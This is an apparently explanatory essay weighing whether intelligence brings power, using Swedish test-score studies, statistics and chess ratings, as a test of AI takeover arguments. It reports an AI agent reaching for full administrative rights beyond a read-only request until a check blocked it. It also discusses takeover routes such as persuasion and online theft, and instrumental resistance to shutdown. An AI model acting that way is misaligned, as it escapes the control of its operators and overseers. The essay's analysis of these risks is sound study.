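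Anthropic also describes an attempt at privilege escalation. A staff member asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but the automated check blocked it. The incident illustrates how an agent can exceed the authority someone meant to give it. Nothing suggests that Claude was seeking power, since software developers often request broader permissions than they need.

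Individuals also delegate to AI. In EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, 16% of people worldwide said that in the previous six months they had used AI that acted for them without intervention, and 11% let it manage their finances and carry out banking tasks.

All of this falls far short of the control a takeover requires. A firm that lets an agent edit files can withdraw the permission the same day. Delegation would bring a takeover closer if withdrawing permission became too disruptive, for example because nobody at the firm could still do the work, or if the agent used its permissions to obtain others without the firm's knowledge. The surveys don't measure whether either of these is happening.

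### Acting through people or without their consent

A system doesn't need authority of its own if it can guide someone who has it. Szilard held no office when he started the chain of events that led to the Uranium Committee, and an AI adviser could likewise affect a president's decisions without having a vote or a bank account. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give this reply some support, though a head of government has rival advisers and more reason to be suspicious than a volunteer in a text chat.

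In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that a mastermind who depends on other people also depends on what they report, and they have interests of their own. When Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine, he relied on a small circle and on informants and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. He had a dictator's authority but still badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. People deceive machines too, as when Uber and Lyft drivers coordinated to trick the companies' pricing software into raising fares. An AI system trying to manipulate people would face the same behaviour, and its targets would have AI tools of their own.

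Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. His examples are good evidence that plans involving many people tend to go wrong, and a threat model that leaves this out is too simple. They are weaker evidence that such plans always fail, because human conspirators also rely on unreliable helpers and some succeed.

Other routes to power need no consent, and conquest is the oldest of them. Elkus quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that criminals have already broken into important systems, stolen huge sums and carried out extortion and blackmail entirely over the internet. The argument from legitimacy is weakest here, because a thief does not need the victim to consider the theft legitimate.

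Even so, much of what a thief can steal has value only while other people recognise it. Stolen money buys things because sellers accept it, and soldiers obey a forged order only while they believe it is genuine. Once people discover the fraud, they can freeze the account or ignore the order. A system that took power this way would have to achieve its goal before anyone found out, or use the time to gain power that doesn't depend on recognition, such as weapons or machines it controls directly.

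## How intelligent the people who hold power are

Step 1 of the objection is that the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. Checking this requires test scores for powerful people, which are hard to get in most countries. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where the military tested nearly every young man for decades and researchers can match the scores to the men's later careers. The tests measure academic intelligence, so the scores are relevant to the objection only if "intelligent" means academically intelligent.

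### Heads of Swedish companies

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) studies the cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height of 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. At 18, the men took a cognitive test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated his noncognitive ability, which covers traits such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability.

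The median head of a large company, one with assets over 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men. That is a little under one standard deviation above average, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He also outscored 92% of men on noncognitive ability and was taller than 74%. The median head of a small company had a higher cognitive score than 66% of men.

Adams and colleagues combined the three traits into one measure, weighting each by how well it predicted that a man would become a chief executive. Noncognitive ability received 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% on this measure.

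Patel guessed that height may correlate better with extreme power than skill at abstract thinking does. These figures suggest the guess is wrong for company heads, since cognitive ability predicted who got the job much better than height did. But Patel had in mind power like Stalin's, which is far greater than that of someone running a large Swedish company.

However, the traits were not enough to identify the future leaders. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company, and the study included only 148 such heads. Many of the 60,000 may never have wanted the job, but about 18,000 had gone into corporate management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many ambitious managers would turn down the top position, and suggest that experience, connections and luck account for much of what the traits do not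 explain.

Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company* reports this result as more than a hundred smarter employees for every top executive. That overstates the result, because these employees are managers from throughout Swedish business, and the measure on which they did better includes personality and height.

Company heads with higher cognitive ability were also paid more, by about 13% per standard deviation when comparing men with the same noncognitive ability and height. The percentage increase was roughly constant across the range of scores, even within the top 4% or so of the population, which Adams and colleagues could divide into four groups of about 1% each.

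But the three traits leave most of the differences in company heads' pay unexplained. Together with controls for the year of the data and the year of the test, they accounted for about 9% of the variation, and the controls alone accounted for more than 2%. Company size and the same controls accounted for 39%. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the highly paid professions, and the traits explained only about a tenth of that premium.

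Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability alone. None of the 148 heads of large companies scored in the bottom fifth of men, but about a dozen scored in the middle band or just below it. Men of the founding generation who ran family firms also had lower average cognitive scores than the heads of non-family firms, so building a business did not require a higher score than being hired to run one.

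### Politicians, doctors and professors

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched scores from the same military tests with records of everyone who had run for Swedish municipal councils or the national parliament. The Swedish test scores that Barak and Edelman cite come from this study. The military reported scores on a scale from 1 to 9. The average man scored 5.1, and the SD was 1.9. The table shows the averages for 2011, with the cognitive scores also converted to approximate IQs. The leadership score is the psychologist's rating from the interview, which averaged 5.3.

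| Group (men only) | Cognitive score | Approximate IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 106 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 110 | 6.6 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 113 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 115 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 118 | 6.5 |

The table supports the objection's claim that clever people work for less clever ones. Doctors and academic economists had higher cognitive scores than members of parliament and the heads of large firms. The economists had much lower leadership scores than the politicians and firm heads. But the cognitive gaps are modest. Doctors outscored members of parliament by about half an SD, so many politicians score higher than many doctors.

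The same data are also evidence that intelligence helps people gain office. Over six elections between 1991 and 2010, the average cognitive score was 5.6 among candidates who lost municipal elections, 6.0 among those who won, 6.4 among mayors and 6.7 among members of parliament. Grace describes the difference between elected representatives and the public as a slightly shifted curve. This is fair for councillors but understates the gap for members of parliament, who were more than 0.8 SD above average.

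Higher scores did not always go with more power, though. Mayors scored slightly lower than members of parliament, even though, according to Dal Bó and colleagues, people commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Swedish municipalities run schools, child care and care for the elderly.

Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own brothers to test whether wealthy families produce both high scores and political careers. The score gap between elected politicians and their brothers was about 70% as large as the gap between those politicians and the population, so most of their advantage was not due to family background. The fathers of elected councillors also had incomes similar to those of the general population.

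Sweden may be unusual. Its voters choose mainly between party lists, and the parties tend to give abler candidates higher places on them. Ability might count for less in countries where candidates need to raise a lot of money or have a famous name. Neither study has cognitive scores for women or covers heads of government or dictators, whose power is closest to the kind the objection is about.

### The ceiling of the test

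The top score on the Swedish scale, 9, goes to about 4% of men, those with an IQ of about 126 or higher. A man who would score 127 on an IQ test and a man who would score 160 both get a 9, so the published averages can't show whether the most powerful people include a few geniuses.

If most heads of large companies were exceptionally intelligent, most of them would have scored 9, the top score. In the data of Adams and colleagues, 25 of the 148 men (16.9%) did. That is four times the share among all men, but it means that at least 83% of these company heads were not exceptionally intelligent. Among doctors, 28.1% scored 9.

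The psychologist Jonathan Wai tried to study the extreme top by using education in place of test scores. In *Investigating America's elite* (2013), he counted how many members of the American elite had attended universities so selective that a typical student was probably in the top 1% of ability. By this measure, about 45% of billionaires, 41% of senators and 21% of members of the House of Representatives were in the top 1%. Adams and colleagues cite his figure of 38.6% for the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States.

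If Wai is right, American leaders are much more exceptional than Swedish ones. Adams and colleagues point out that the Swedish companies are smaller on average, but doubt that leaders in other countries would be very different.

A more likely explanation is that education is a poor stand-in for ability. Selective universities admit some students for their family connections or athletic skill, and students differ widely in ability within one university. An elite university also introduces its students to future investors, employers and politicians, so its graduates might be common among the powerful even if their intelligence made no difference to their careers. In the Swedish data, years of schooling correlated at only 0.51 with cognitive scores. A man two SDs above average in schooling would be about one SD above average in ability. Years of schooling are a cruder measure than Wai's, but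 the Swedish researchers had test scores and did not need to infer ability from a degree.

### Following exceptional children

Another way to get past the ceiling is to follow exceptionally able children into adulthood. For *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2014), David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell followed 1,650 people who at 13 had been in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning. In middle age, 2.3% of them were top executives at Fortune 500 or other well-known companies, 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents.

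These people were far more likely than the average American to become top executives, but about 98% of them did not. This fits step 1, although many of them may have preferred science or medicine to running a company.

Research on the same project also found that, within the top 1%, those with the highest scores at 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than those who had only just qualified. So ability kept making a difference to scientific work well above the top of the Swedish scale. The researchers did not establish the same for political or corporate power, because so few participants held it that a difference would be hard to detect.

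An older study, begun in 1921 by the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman, is less informative. It followed about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs above 135. Many became professors, lawyers and executives, but none won a Nobel Prize. Terman's team had also tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and turned them away, and both later won the physics prize. This is weak evidence that high IQ matters little, though people often cite it for that purpose, because Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 would probably win none even if its members were many times more likely than other people to win one. Terman also wrote letters of recommendation for some of his subjects, which makes their successes less reliable evidence for the value of intelligence.

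### High earners

Income is a rough measure of one kind of power, because money pays for other people's work. Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She takes this modest difference as evidence that intelligence is not a large factor in success.

Averages like these could hide a stronger effect among the very rich. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) tested this in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, using the military test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Over most of the wage range, men who earned more had clearly higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the population average, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

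The researchers found a weaker plateau for occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), cognitive ability did not explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament. One explanation, quoted by the University of Amsterdam (2023), is that luck "probably plays a major role", along with the social environment a person is born into.

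If the plateau were general, it would help the objection, because a person's fortune would not be evidence of ability beyond a fairly modest level. But within weeks, Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, reported finding no plateau in Finland. The Finnish military also tests conscripts, and Terviö measured earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The two countries' results looked almost the same for the lower 90% of earners. Above that point, average ability in Finland kept rising, and rose faster near the top. The top 1% of earners had an average cognitive score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

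Terviö also calculated the average earnings of men at each level of ability. Earnings rose across the whole range, and somewhat faster at the top. This result is more relevant to the objection than the Swedish plateau is, because the objection depends on how much ability adds to a person's chances, not on how able the rich are.

Terviö could not explain the difference between the countries. He suggests that the countries may treat business income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden did not try hard on the test. His draft is preliminary, and his wage data replaced the highest wages with a typical figure for that group, though this should have made the rise at the top look weaker. Adams and colleagues also found no levelling off in pay among Swedish company heads, though these are a small part of all top earners. The plateau is therefore a doubtful basis for any general claim.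 Still, the typical top earner in both countries was well above average in ability but not exceptional.

### Whether leaders can be too intelligent

Some people explain the shortage of geniuses in power by arguing that very intelligent leaders lose touch with their followers. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this into a mathematical theory in 1985. Antonakis, House and Simonton reported the first direct test of the theory in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017).

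Simonton assumes that people accept as leaders those who solve problems better than they do. If nothing else mattered, more intelligence would always help a leader, though by less and less as fewer people remained to surpass. But he adds that followers can't understand a leader who is more than one standard deviation above them in intelligence, and that leaders face criticism from group members who are more intelligent than they are.

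Suppose that intelligence in the group follows a bell curve and that the leader is z SDs above the group's average. Φ(z) is the share of the group below that level. The leader's influence is then the share who are less intelligent but can still follow, minus the share who are more intelligent and can criticise:

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)].

The share of a group that can follow a leader, minus the share that can criticise the leader, is greatest when the leader's intelligence is at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2 SDs above the group's average. At that point about 31% of the group can follow and 12% can criticise. A leader 2.5 SDs above the average would have almost no intellectual rivals, but only about 6% of the group would be less intelligent and still able to follow. The best level depends on the group's average, so a parliament would accept a more intelligent leader than a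 street gang would.

To test the prediction, Antonakis and colleagues gave an IQ test to 379 middle managers working in 30 countries. The managers' subordinates, colleagues and superiors rated their leadership. The researchers assumed that the subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, which put the predicted peak at about 124. The ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120, close enough to fit the theory. According to the British Psychological Society, the decline was statistically significant above an IQ of 128. Very intelligent managers used good leadership methods less but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did not use harmful ones more.

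Yarvin relies on a similar rule of thumb, that leaders are one SD above their followers. There is some evidence for this. The managers' ratings peaked at almost exactly 121, which is one SD above a group average of 106. The median head of a large Swedish company was also about one SD above the average man, but the people who report directly to him are probably above average too, which would make the gap between him and them smaller.

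The rule has much weaker support as a general limit on power. The University of Lausanne notes that the study relied on people's perceptions of managers rather than objective performance. John Antonakis, its lead author, expects a very high IQ to cause fewer problems in strategic roles, where people judge a leader mainly by results. This fits the Swedish pay data, in which even the top 1% in ability showed no clear penalty. Antonakis and colleagues also cite Simonton's research on American presidents, which found that the more brilliant ones tended to perform better in office but won their elections by narrower margins.

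The theory also assumes that intelligent leaders do not simplify what they say, because followers would find a simplified message condescending and more intelligent colleagues would find it crude. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if a leader could simplify a message and have everyone accept it, the limit on understanding would no longer apply. More intelligence would then never reduce influence. So very intelligent leaders may have difficulty partly because of how they communicate, which some people can learn to improve.

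Across many studies, the correlation between measured intelligence and ratings of a leader's effectiveness is positive but small, at about 0.17. It may be small because ratings rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall, as Antonakis and colleagues suggest, or because other qualities matter more.

Step 1 is therefore largely right about academic intelligence, at least for company heads and elected politicians. They are usually more intelligent than the people they lead, by roughly half to one SD, but they are rarely exceptional. The evidence is strongest for Swedish men and does not cover the few people who have ruled large countries alone. It also does not support the stronger claim that power goes to people regardless of their intelligence, since leaders in every group the Swedish researchers tested scored above average.

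## What a weak link between intelligence and power shows

Step 2 of the objection infers from the shortage of geniuses in power that more intelligence adds little power. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that height is of little use to a basketball player. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in the league, as Lewis observes in *Why the tails come apart* (2014). Similarly, the tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time.

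### Why the highest in one trait are rarely the highest in the result

Lewis explains this by pointing out that other things matter too, and that people who are extreme in one trait are usually ordinary in the others. He imagines a world in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Both follow a bell curve, and more of either always makes a person richer.

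Suppose that ten people in this world are at least 4 SD above average in intelligence. On a bell curve, about 400 others are then between 3 and 4 SD above average. Only one person in 44 is at least 2 SD above average in conscientiousness, which probably includes none of the ten but about nine of the 400. Someone with 3 SD of intelligence and 2 SD of conscientiousness has a total of 5, while someone with 4 SD of intelligence and average conscientiousness has a total of only 4. The ten are richer than the 400 on average, but the richest person is probably not one of the ten, even though the correlation between intelligence and wealth in this world is 0.71, which is very high for a single human trait.

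The pattern appears wherever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* gives the example of arm strength and grip strength. The two are closely correlated, but the person with the strongest arm has a weaker grip than a couple of other people.

A rival explanation is that very high intelligence does harm, as Simonton's theory of leadership implies. Lewis thinks such hidden drawbacks are common but doubts that they explain every case. If other traits are the whole explanation, average power keeps rising with intelligence, but if very high intelligence does harm, average power falls beyond some point. The evidence for a fall comes mostly from opinions about leaders. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* mentions earlier research that found groups with smarter leaders do better by objective measures.

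### A worked example

A simple model shows how few geniuses would hold power even if intelligence helped at every level. Suppose that

power = r × intelligence + √(1 − r²) × everything else,

where each quantity is a distance from the average in SDs and follows a bell curve, and "everything else" is unrelated to intelligence. To be among the most powerful one in a million, a person needs a power of at least 4.75 SD.

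Suppose the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.5. Someone 4 SD above average in intelligence then has an expected power 2 SD above average, with a scatter of 0.87 SD around it. To reach 4.75 SD in power, that person has to beat the expectation by 2.75 SD, or about 3.2 times the scatter, and has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of doing so. A person of average intelligence has to beat an expectation of 0 by about 5.5 times the scatter, and has about a 1 in 49 million chance. The table also gives the results for a correlation of 0.3.

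| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the top one in a million, at 4 SD in intelligence | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Same chance, at average intelligence | 1 in 49 million | 1 in 3.2 million |
| How many times better the odds are at 4 SD | about 36,000 | about 300 |
| Average intelligence of the most powerful one in a million | +2.5 SD | +1.5 SD |
| Share of them at or above 4 SD in intelligence | 4% | 0.4% |

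In a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 are in the top one-millionth for power, and about 250,000 are geniuses, defined as at least 4 SD above average in intelligence. If the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.5, about 320 of the geniuses would be among the 8,000. An observer would correctly report that almost no geniuses are powerful and that few of the powerful are geniuses. But intelligence still helps everyone in this world, because the formula makes each person's power increase with their intelligence.

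Lewis's post gives the same example, in which 4 SD in one quantity leads to an expected 2 SD in another, but it calls the 0.5 an "R-square". R-square is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in power, not half.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation between intelligence and power across a whole population. Real power is also far more unequal than a bell curve allows. A head of state can command millions of people, while on a bell curve the most powerful person in a million is only about 5 SD above average. This inequality makes a small chance of reaching the top more valuable, but it does not change the odds in the table, which depend only on how people rank.

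The more doubtful assumption is that the same straight-line relation holds among the most extreme people. With a correlation of 0.5, if intelligence stopped helping at 2 SD, a genius's chance would fall from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 140,000, the same as for anyone else above 2 SD. That is still about 360 times an average person's chance.

The lower correlation is probably closer to the truth. The typical head of a large Swedish company scored about 1 SD above average. If the 148 such men were the most powerful of the 1.3 million in the study, a correlation of about 0.25 would produce that score. Some of the other men, such as government ministers, surely had as much power, so the real correlation may be a little higher. Even at 0.25, the odds for someone 4 SD above average are more than 100 times those of an average person.

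### Correlation and the size of an effect

A weak correlation can also hide a strong effect. Let b be the amount of power that each unit of intelligence adds, s the spread of intelligence in the group, and e the spread in power that comes from everything else. Then

r = b × s / √(b² × s² + e²).

The correlation therefore depends on how much the people in a group differ in intelligence, as well as on how much intelligence helps them. In the worked example, b is 0.5, s is 1 and e is 0.87, which gives a correlation of 0.5. In a group of senior managers whose intelligence varied only 0.3 times as much as the population's, the correlation would fall to 0.17, although an extra unit of intelligence would add just as much power. Similarly, the driver usually decides a race between cars with nearly identical engines, but a car with twice the horsepower would still have a large advantage.

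In the Swedish pay data, company heads with higher cognitive ability earned clearly more, even though their measured traits explained little of the variation in pay.

Selection can even reverse a correlation. A reader commenting on *Why the tails come apart* calls this Berkson's paradox and illustrates it with the SAT, the American university entrance test. Mathematical and verbal scores rise together among all test takers, but they can be negatively correlated within a single university, because the university admits students with similar total scores. A student there with a low mathematics score probably got in because of a high verbal score.

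Parliaments and boardrooms select people in a similar way. If reaching parliament takes a high enough total of intelligence and charm, the less intelligent members will tend to be more charming. Someone who knows only politicians could conclude that intelligence is useless or even a handicap in politics, although it helped every member get there. The objection's contrast between physicists and presidents has the same weakness, because both groups were heavily selected, for different traits.

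A low correlation between intelligence and power could mean that intelligence has little effect on power, or that it has a large effect but people differ too little in intelligence for the effect to stand out. The second possibility matters more for AI than for people, because an AI system could be further from the human average than any person is.

### The exchange with Barak and Edelman

Barak and Edelman make the inference in step 2 explicitly. They expect AI's main advantage over people to be the ability to process large amounts of information quickly, which IQ scores roughly measure in humans. They argue that if this skill were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about 3 SD above average, but the Swedish leaders do not come from that group.

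In the worked example, the most powerful one in a million people would average 3 SD above the mean in intelligence only if the correlation between intelligence and power were about 0.6. Finding that leaders score lower than that is good evidence against a correlation that high, but it is consistent with all the advantages in the table.

Readers made similar replies when Barak and Edelman posted the essay on LessWrong. One argued that successful chief executives need intelligence, charisma, luck and emotional perceptiveness. Most will then be moderately intelligent, because very high IQs are rare and the smartest people aren't much more likely to have the other traits. More intelligence might still help at every level if the other traits were held constant.

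Another reader thought the data on executives were almost worthless as evidence about long-term planning, because mental abilities are only modestly correlated with each other, experience counts for a lot, and boards do not always choose the person who would perform best. This reader took chief executives' high pay and ability to move between companies as some evidence that their abilities make a large difference. Edelman, speaking only for himself, agreed that the point about executives might be the weakest in the essay.

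Barak defended it by arguing that if extra information-processing ability still helped at human levels, people with much more of it would have a distinct advantage as leaders, and they do not seem to. But the geniuses in the worked example have an enormous advantage and are still rare at the top, so rarity at the top does not show whether ability helps. Barak also guessed, more narrowly, that going from 2 to 3 SD helps a chief executive less than it helps a mathematician. This may well be true, but testing it would require knowing the chance of success at each level of ability, which the average scores of successful people do not provide.

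The essay also argues that if smarter chief executives did better, boards would presumably have hired them already, given how much companies pay for the job. But the most intelligent candidate will usually be weaker in something else the job requires, so a board that valued intelligence highly could still be right to choose someone else.

The objectors' best answer is to accept the statistics and point out how much of the variation in power comes from factors other than intelligence: 75% when the correlation between the two is 0.5, and 91% when it is 0.3. Even with the higher correlation, 1,399 out of 1,400 people at 4 SD in intelligence fail to reach the top. Barak argues that great leaders succeed because their talents match their situation, and cites Steve Jobs, who made Apple a giant but failed at his other computer company, NeXT. Edelman adds that even if smarter executives would do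 better, an ordinary executive might get the same benefit by using AI tools.

An AI system might lack much of what "everything else" contains, such as a reputation, connections and the legal right to hold office. In the model with a correlation of 0.5, a system that was average in all of this would need to be 9.5 SD above average in intelligence to reach the top one in a million in power. If it were 2 SD below average in everything else, it would need to be 13 SD above average in intelligence. No human is close to these levels, so the model's assumption of a linear relationship is only a guess there.

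Defenders of the risk argument can reply that future AI systems may be superhuman at whatever mental property brings power. This is a fair answer for persistence and charm, but not for a reputation or a right to hold office, which other people have to grant.

### Whether gifted people want power

Wanting power is also part of "everything else", and many gifted people may not want it. Samuli Knüpfer, who worked on the study of Swedish company heads, suggested to Science Norway that many of the smartest people cannot imagine being a chief executive. They may think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money. Lack of interest explains the doctors and physicists better than it explains the many able managers in his study who never reached the top.

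Lack of interest in power can make ability look less useful for gaining it than it is. A person's chance of gaining power is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. If only one in ten of the people at 4 SD tried, an overall chance of 1 in 1,400 would mean a chance of 1 in 140 for those who tried.

A better test compares only people who sought power. In Swedish municipal elections, the winners scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in ability than the losers, so ability seems to help a little among people who want office. The gap may understate the effect, because parties had already selected the candidates.

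If few geniuses hold power because few of them want it, the objection no longer gives a reason to think that a superintelligence would lose a struggle for control. It suggests instead that a superintelligence might not seek control, which would depend on its goals.

In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski uses the story of his brilliant, idle roommate to argue that people who expect any intelligent agent to improve itself or conquer the galaxy assume too much about motivation. He jokes that an AI system might use its "powers of hyperpersuasion" only to get people to bring it brownies. He thus grants that the system could make people do what it wants, and denies only that it would use this ability for anything important.

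The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, agrees that humans are not maximizers, meaning they do not push a single goal as far as it will go. It takes this as a hint that developers could build AI systems with limited aims, but argues that they will not do so by default. Companies profit from systems that solve more kinds of problems faster, and have no similar reason to build one that only plays *World of Warcraft*. Maximization is also easier to specify than laziness, because the mathematics of economics and AI describes agents that maximize something.

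MIRI adds that a system could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so it could resist being switched off even if nobody had given it a desire to survive. The roommate had no such reason to seek control, since he could already do what he wanted.

The argument from profit is only partly convincing. Companies have a reason to build diligent and capable systems, but customers also want agents that stop when the job is done and stay within their permissions. The argument about specification has become weaker because developers now train models on examples and rewards, and a simple reward does not guarantee a simple goal in the trained model. The careers of gifted people are a poor guide to how often such training produces systems that seek control, which is better studied through experiments on AI systems.

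## Whether differences between people predict the effect of larger gaps

If people differ only a little in intelligence, comparing them could hide a large effect of intelligence on power. Defenders of the risk argument use this point against step 3 of the objection, the claim that what holds among people also holds for AI systems more intelligent than any person. They prefer to compare humans with chimpanzees. That gap in intelligence is much larger than the gap between any two healthy adults, and humans now decide whether chimpanzees survive.

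### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this reply in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a long scale of intelligence, whereas in everyday life, he writes, the scale seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein. The two men almost touch on his scale because he measures distance by brain design. Their brains have the same parts and differ only in small genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. Bostrom uses the same contrast in *Superintelligence* to explain why AI might seem to pass human ability suddenly.

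The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates the idea with invented numbers. An intuitive scale might give chimpanzees 30 points, the village idiot 60, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. A scale that follows evolutionary history would give chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees and about five million more to reach humans, but an Einstein can appear through ordinary variation.

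If the second scale is right, the Swedish data on politicians and company heads cover only a few points on it, too few to show the effect of a much larger gap.

Nobody has a unit for these distances. IQ ranks people against other people, so it can't measure how far a person is from a chimpanzee. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries a measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (a factor of five compared with three) but smaller as a difference (2 points compared with 5), and nothing in the data favours either method.

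Brain design is also a poor guide to ability. The FAQ itself says that the changes in brain structure between chimpanzees and humans were very minor. If minor changes had such large effects, Einstein and the village idiot could have had similar brains but very different abilities. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* makes the same point with running, since people's bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

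### The human range in chess

Grace tests the claim of a narrow human range with chess, because chess has a common scale of skill, the Elo rating. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes most when the result is a surprise. According to Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should be ten times as likely to win as to lose. More generally,

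expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

Grace puts the gap between the worst and best human players at about 2,000 points. She puts the gap between random moves and amateur play at perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, a wide range because it comes from guesses on an online chess forum. The first gap is therefore between about 70% and 500% of the size of the second. Neither figure fits the view that the worst and best humans are very close together on the scale of ability.

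AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's list, has compared humans with machines in more detail. In its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace rates beginners at about 800. The highest human rating was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014, and the best program in July 2020 was rated 3,558. The table converts the gaps into odds.

| Comparison | Elo gap | Odds for the stronger side |
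|---|---|---|
| Amateur against random moves, low guess | 400 | 10 to 1 |
| Best program of 2020 against Carlsen's peak | 676 | 49 to 1 |
| Carlsen's peak against a beginner | 2,082 | 160,000 to 1 |
| Amateur against random moves, high guess | 2,800 | 10 million to 1 |

If "amateur" means a beginner rated 800, the human range covers between 37% and 66% of the distance from random play to the best program of 2020.

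Machines also took a long time to cross that range. A program from 1957 played at about beginner level, though the source for its rating is weak, and no program exceeded every human rating until 2006, 49 years later. The FAQ had used Go as an example of a rapid crossing, but its author later called Grace's evidence for gradual progress "very convincing" on Slate Star Codex. The 49 years partly reflect how fast computers improved, but such a long crossing would be surprising if the best and worst human players were almost equally good.

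### Whether chess is a fair measure

Chess has advantages as a test because the results are objective, humans and machines play the same game, and it is a contest, like a struggle for power. But Elo measures the odds of winning, and a modest advantage can produce very long odds if it applies many times in a game. Suppose a game consists of 101 small exchanges and whoever wins more of them wins the game. A player who wins 60% of the exchanges will win about 98% of the games. That corresponds to an Elo gap of nearly 700 points, about as large as the gap between Carlsen and the best program of 2020. So human players could differ widely in Elo while differing much less in the underlying mental ability.

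The scale is also unreliable across large gaps. Berg found that in about 2.1 million games between strong human players, players rated much lower than their opponents did better than the formula predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between top programs, the much lower-rated programs did worse than it predicts. A player who moves at random almost never beats a competent one, so researchers have to estimate the gap between them by adding up smaller gaps, and errors in the formula can accumulate.

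Chess also leaves out chimpanzees, the animal that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument. They can't learn the rules, so Grace has to compare people's play with random moves instead. Much of the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster comes from years of practice rather than a difference in ability.

Another reason for doubt is that the human brain did not evolve for chess. Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. When she needs a calculator, she builds a very slow one out of *Minecraft* blocks. Human chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, and some may find better workarounds than others. However, the essay notes that people also vary widely in how well they drive, even though driving uses abilities that did evolve, such as recognising and avoiding objects.

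Some evidence comes from outside games. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. It also cites a Putnam mathematics competition for university students in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. These differences could come from training or motivation as well as intelligence.

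AI Impacts also argues that differences between people reveal little about minds beyond the human range. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in mental performance no matter how hard it was to improve on the human brain. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that does not show how easy it would be to build a better one. By this account, many differences between people reflect how well the same design is working, whereas an AI system has a different design.

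It is therefore doubtful that people differ only slightly in performance. But chess only partly supports the objection. A grandmaster almost always beats a beginner because both start with the same pieces, whereas a president starts with far more power than a brilliant outsider. These unequal starts may explain the shortage of geniuses in power better than small differences in ability do. A much more capable system could overcome a larger disadvantage, but we can't estimate how large from the chess figures, because they come from games with equal starts.

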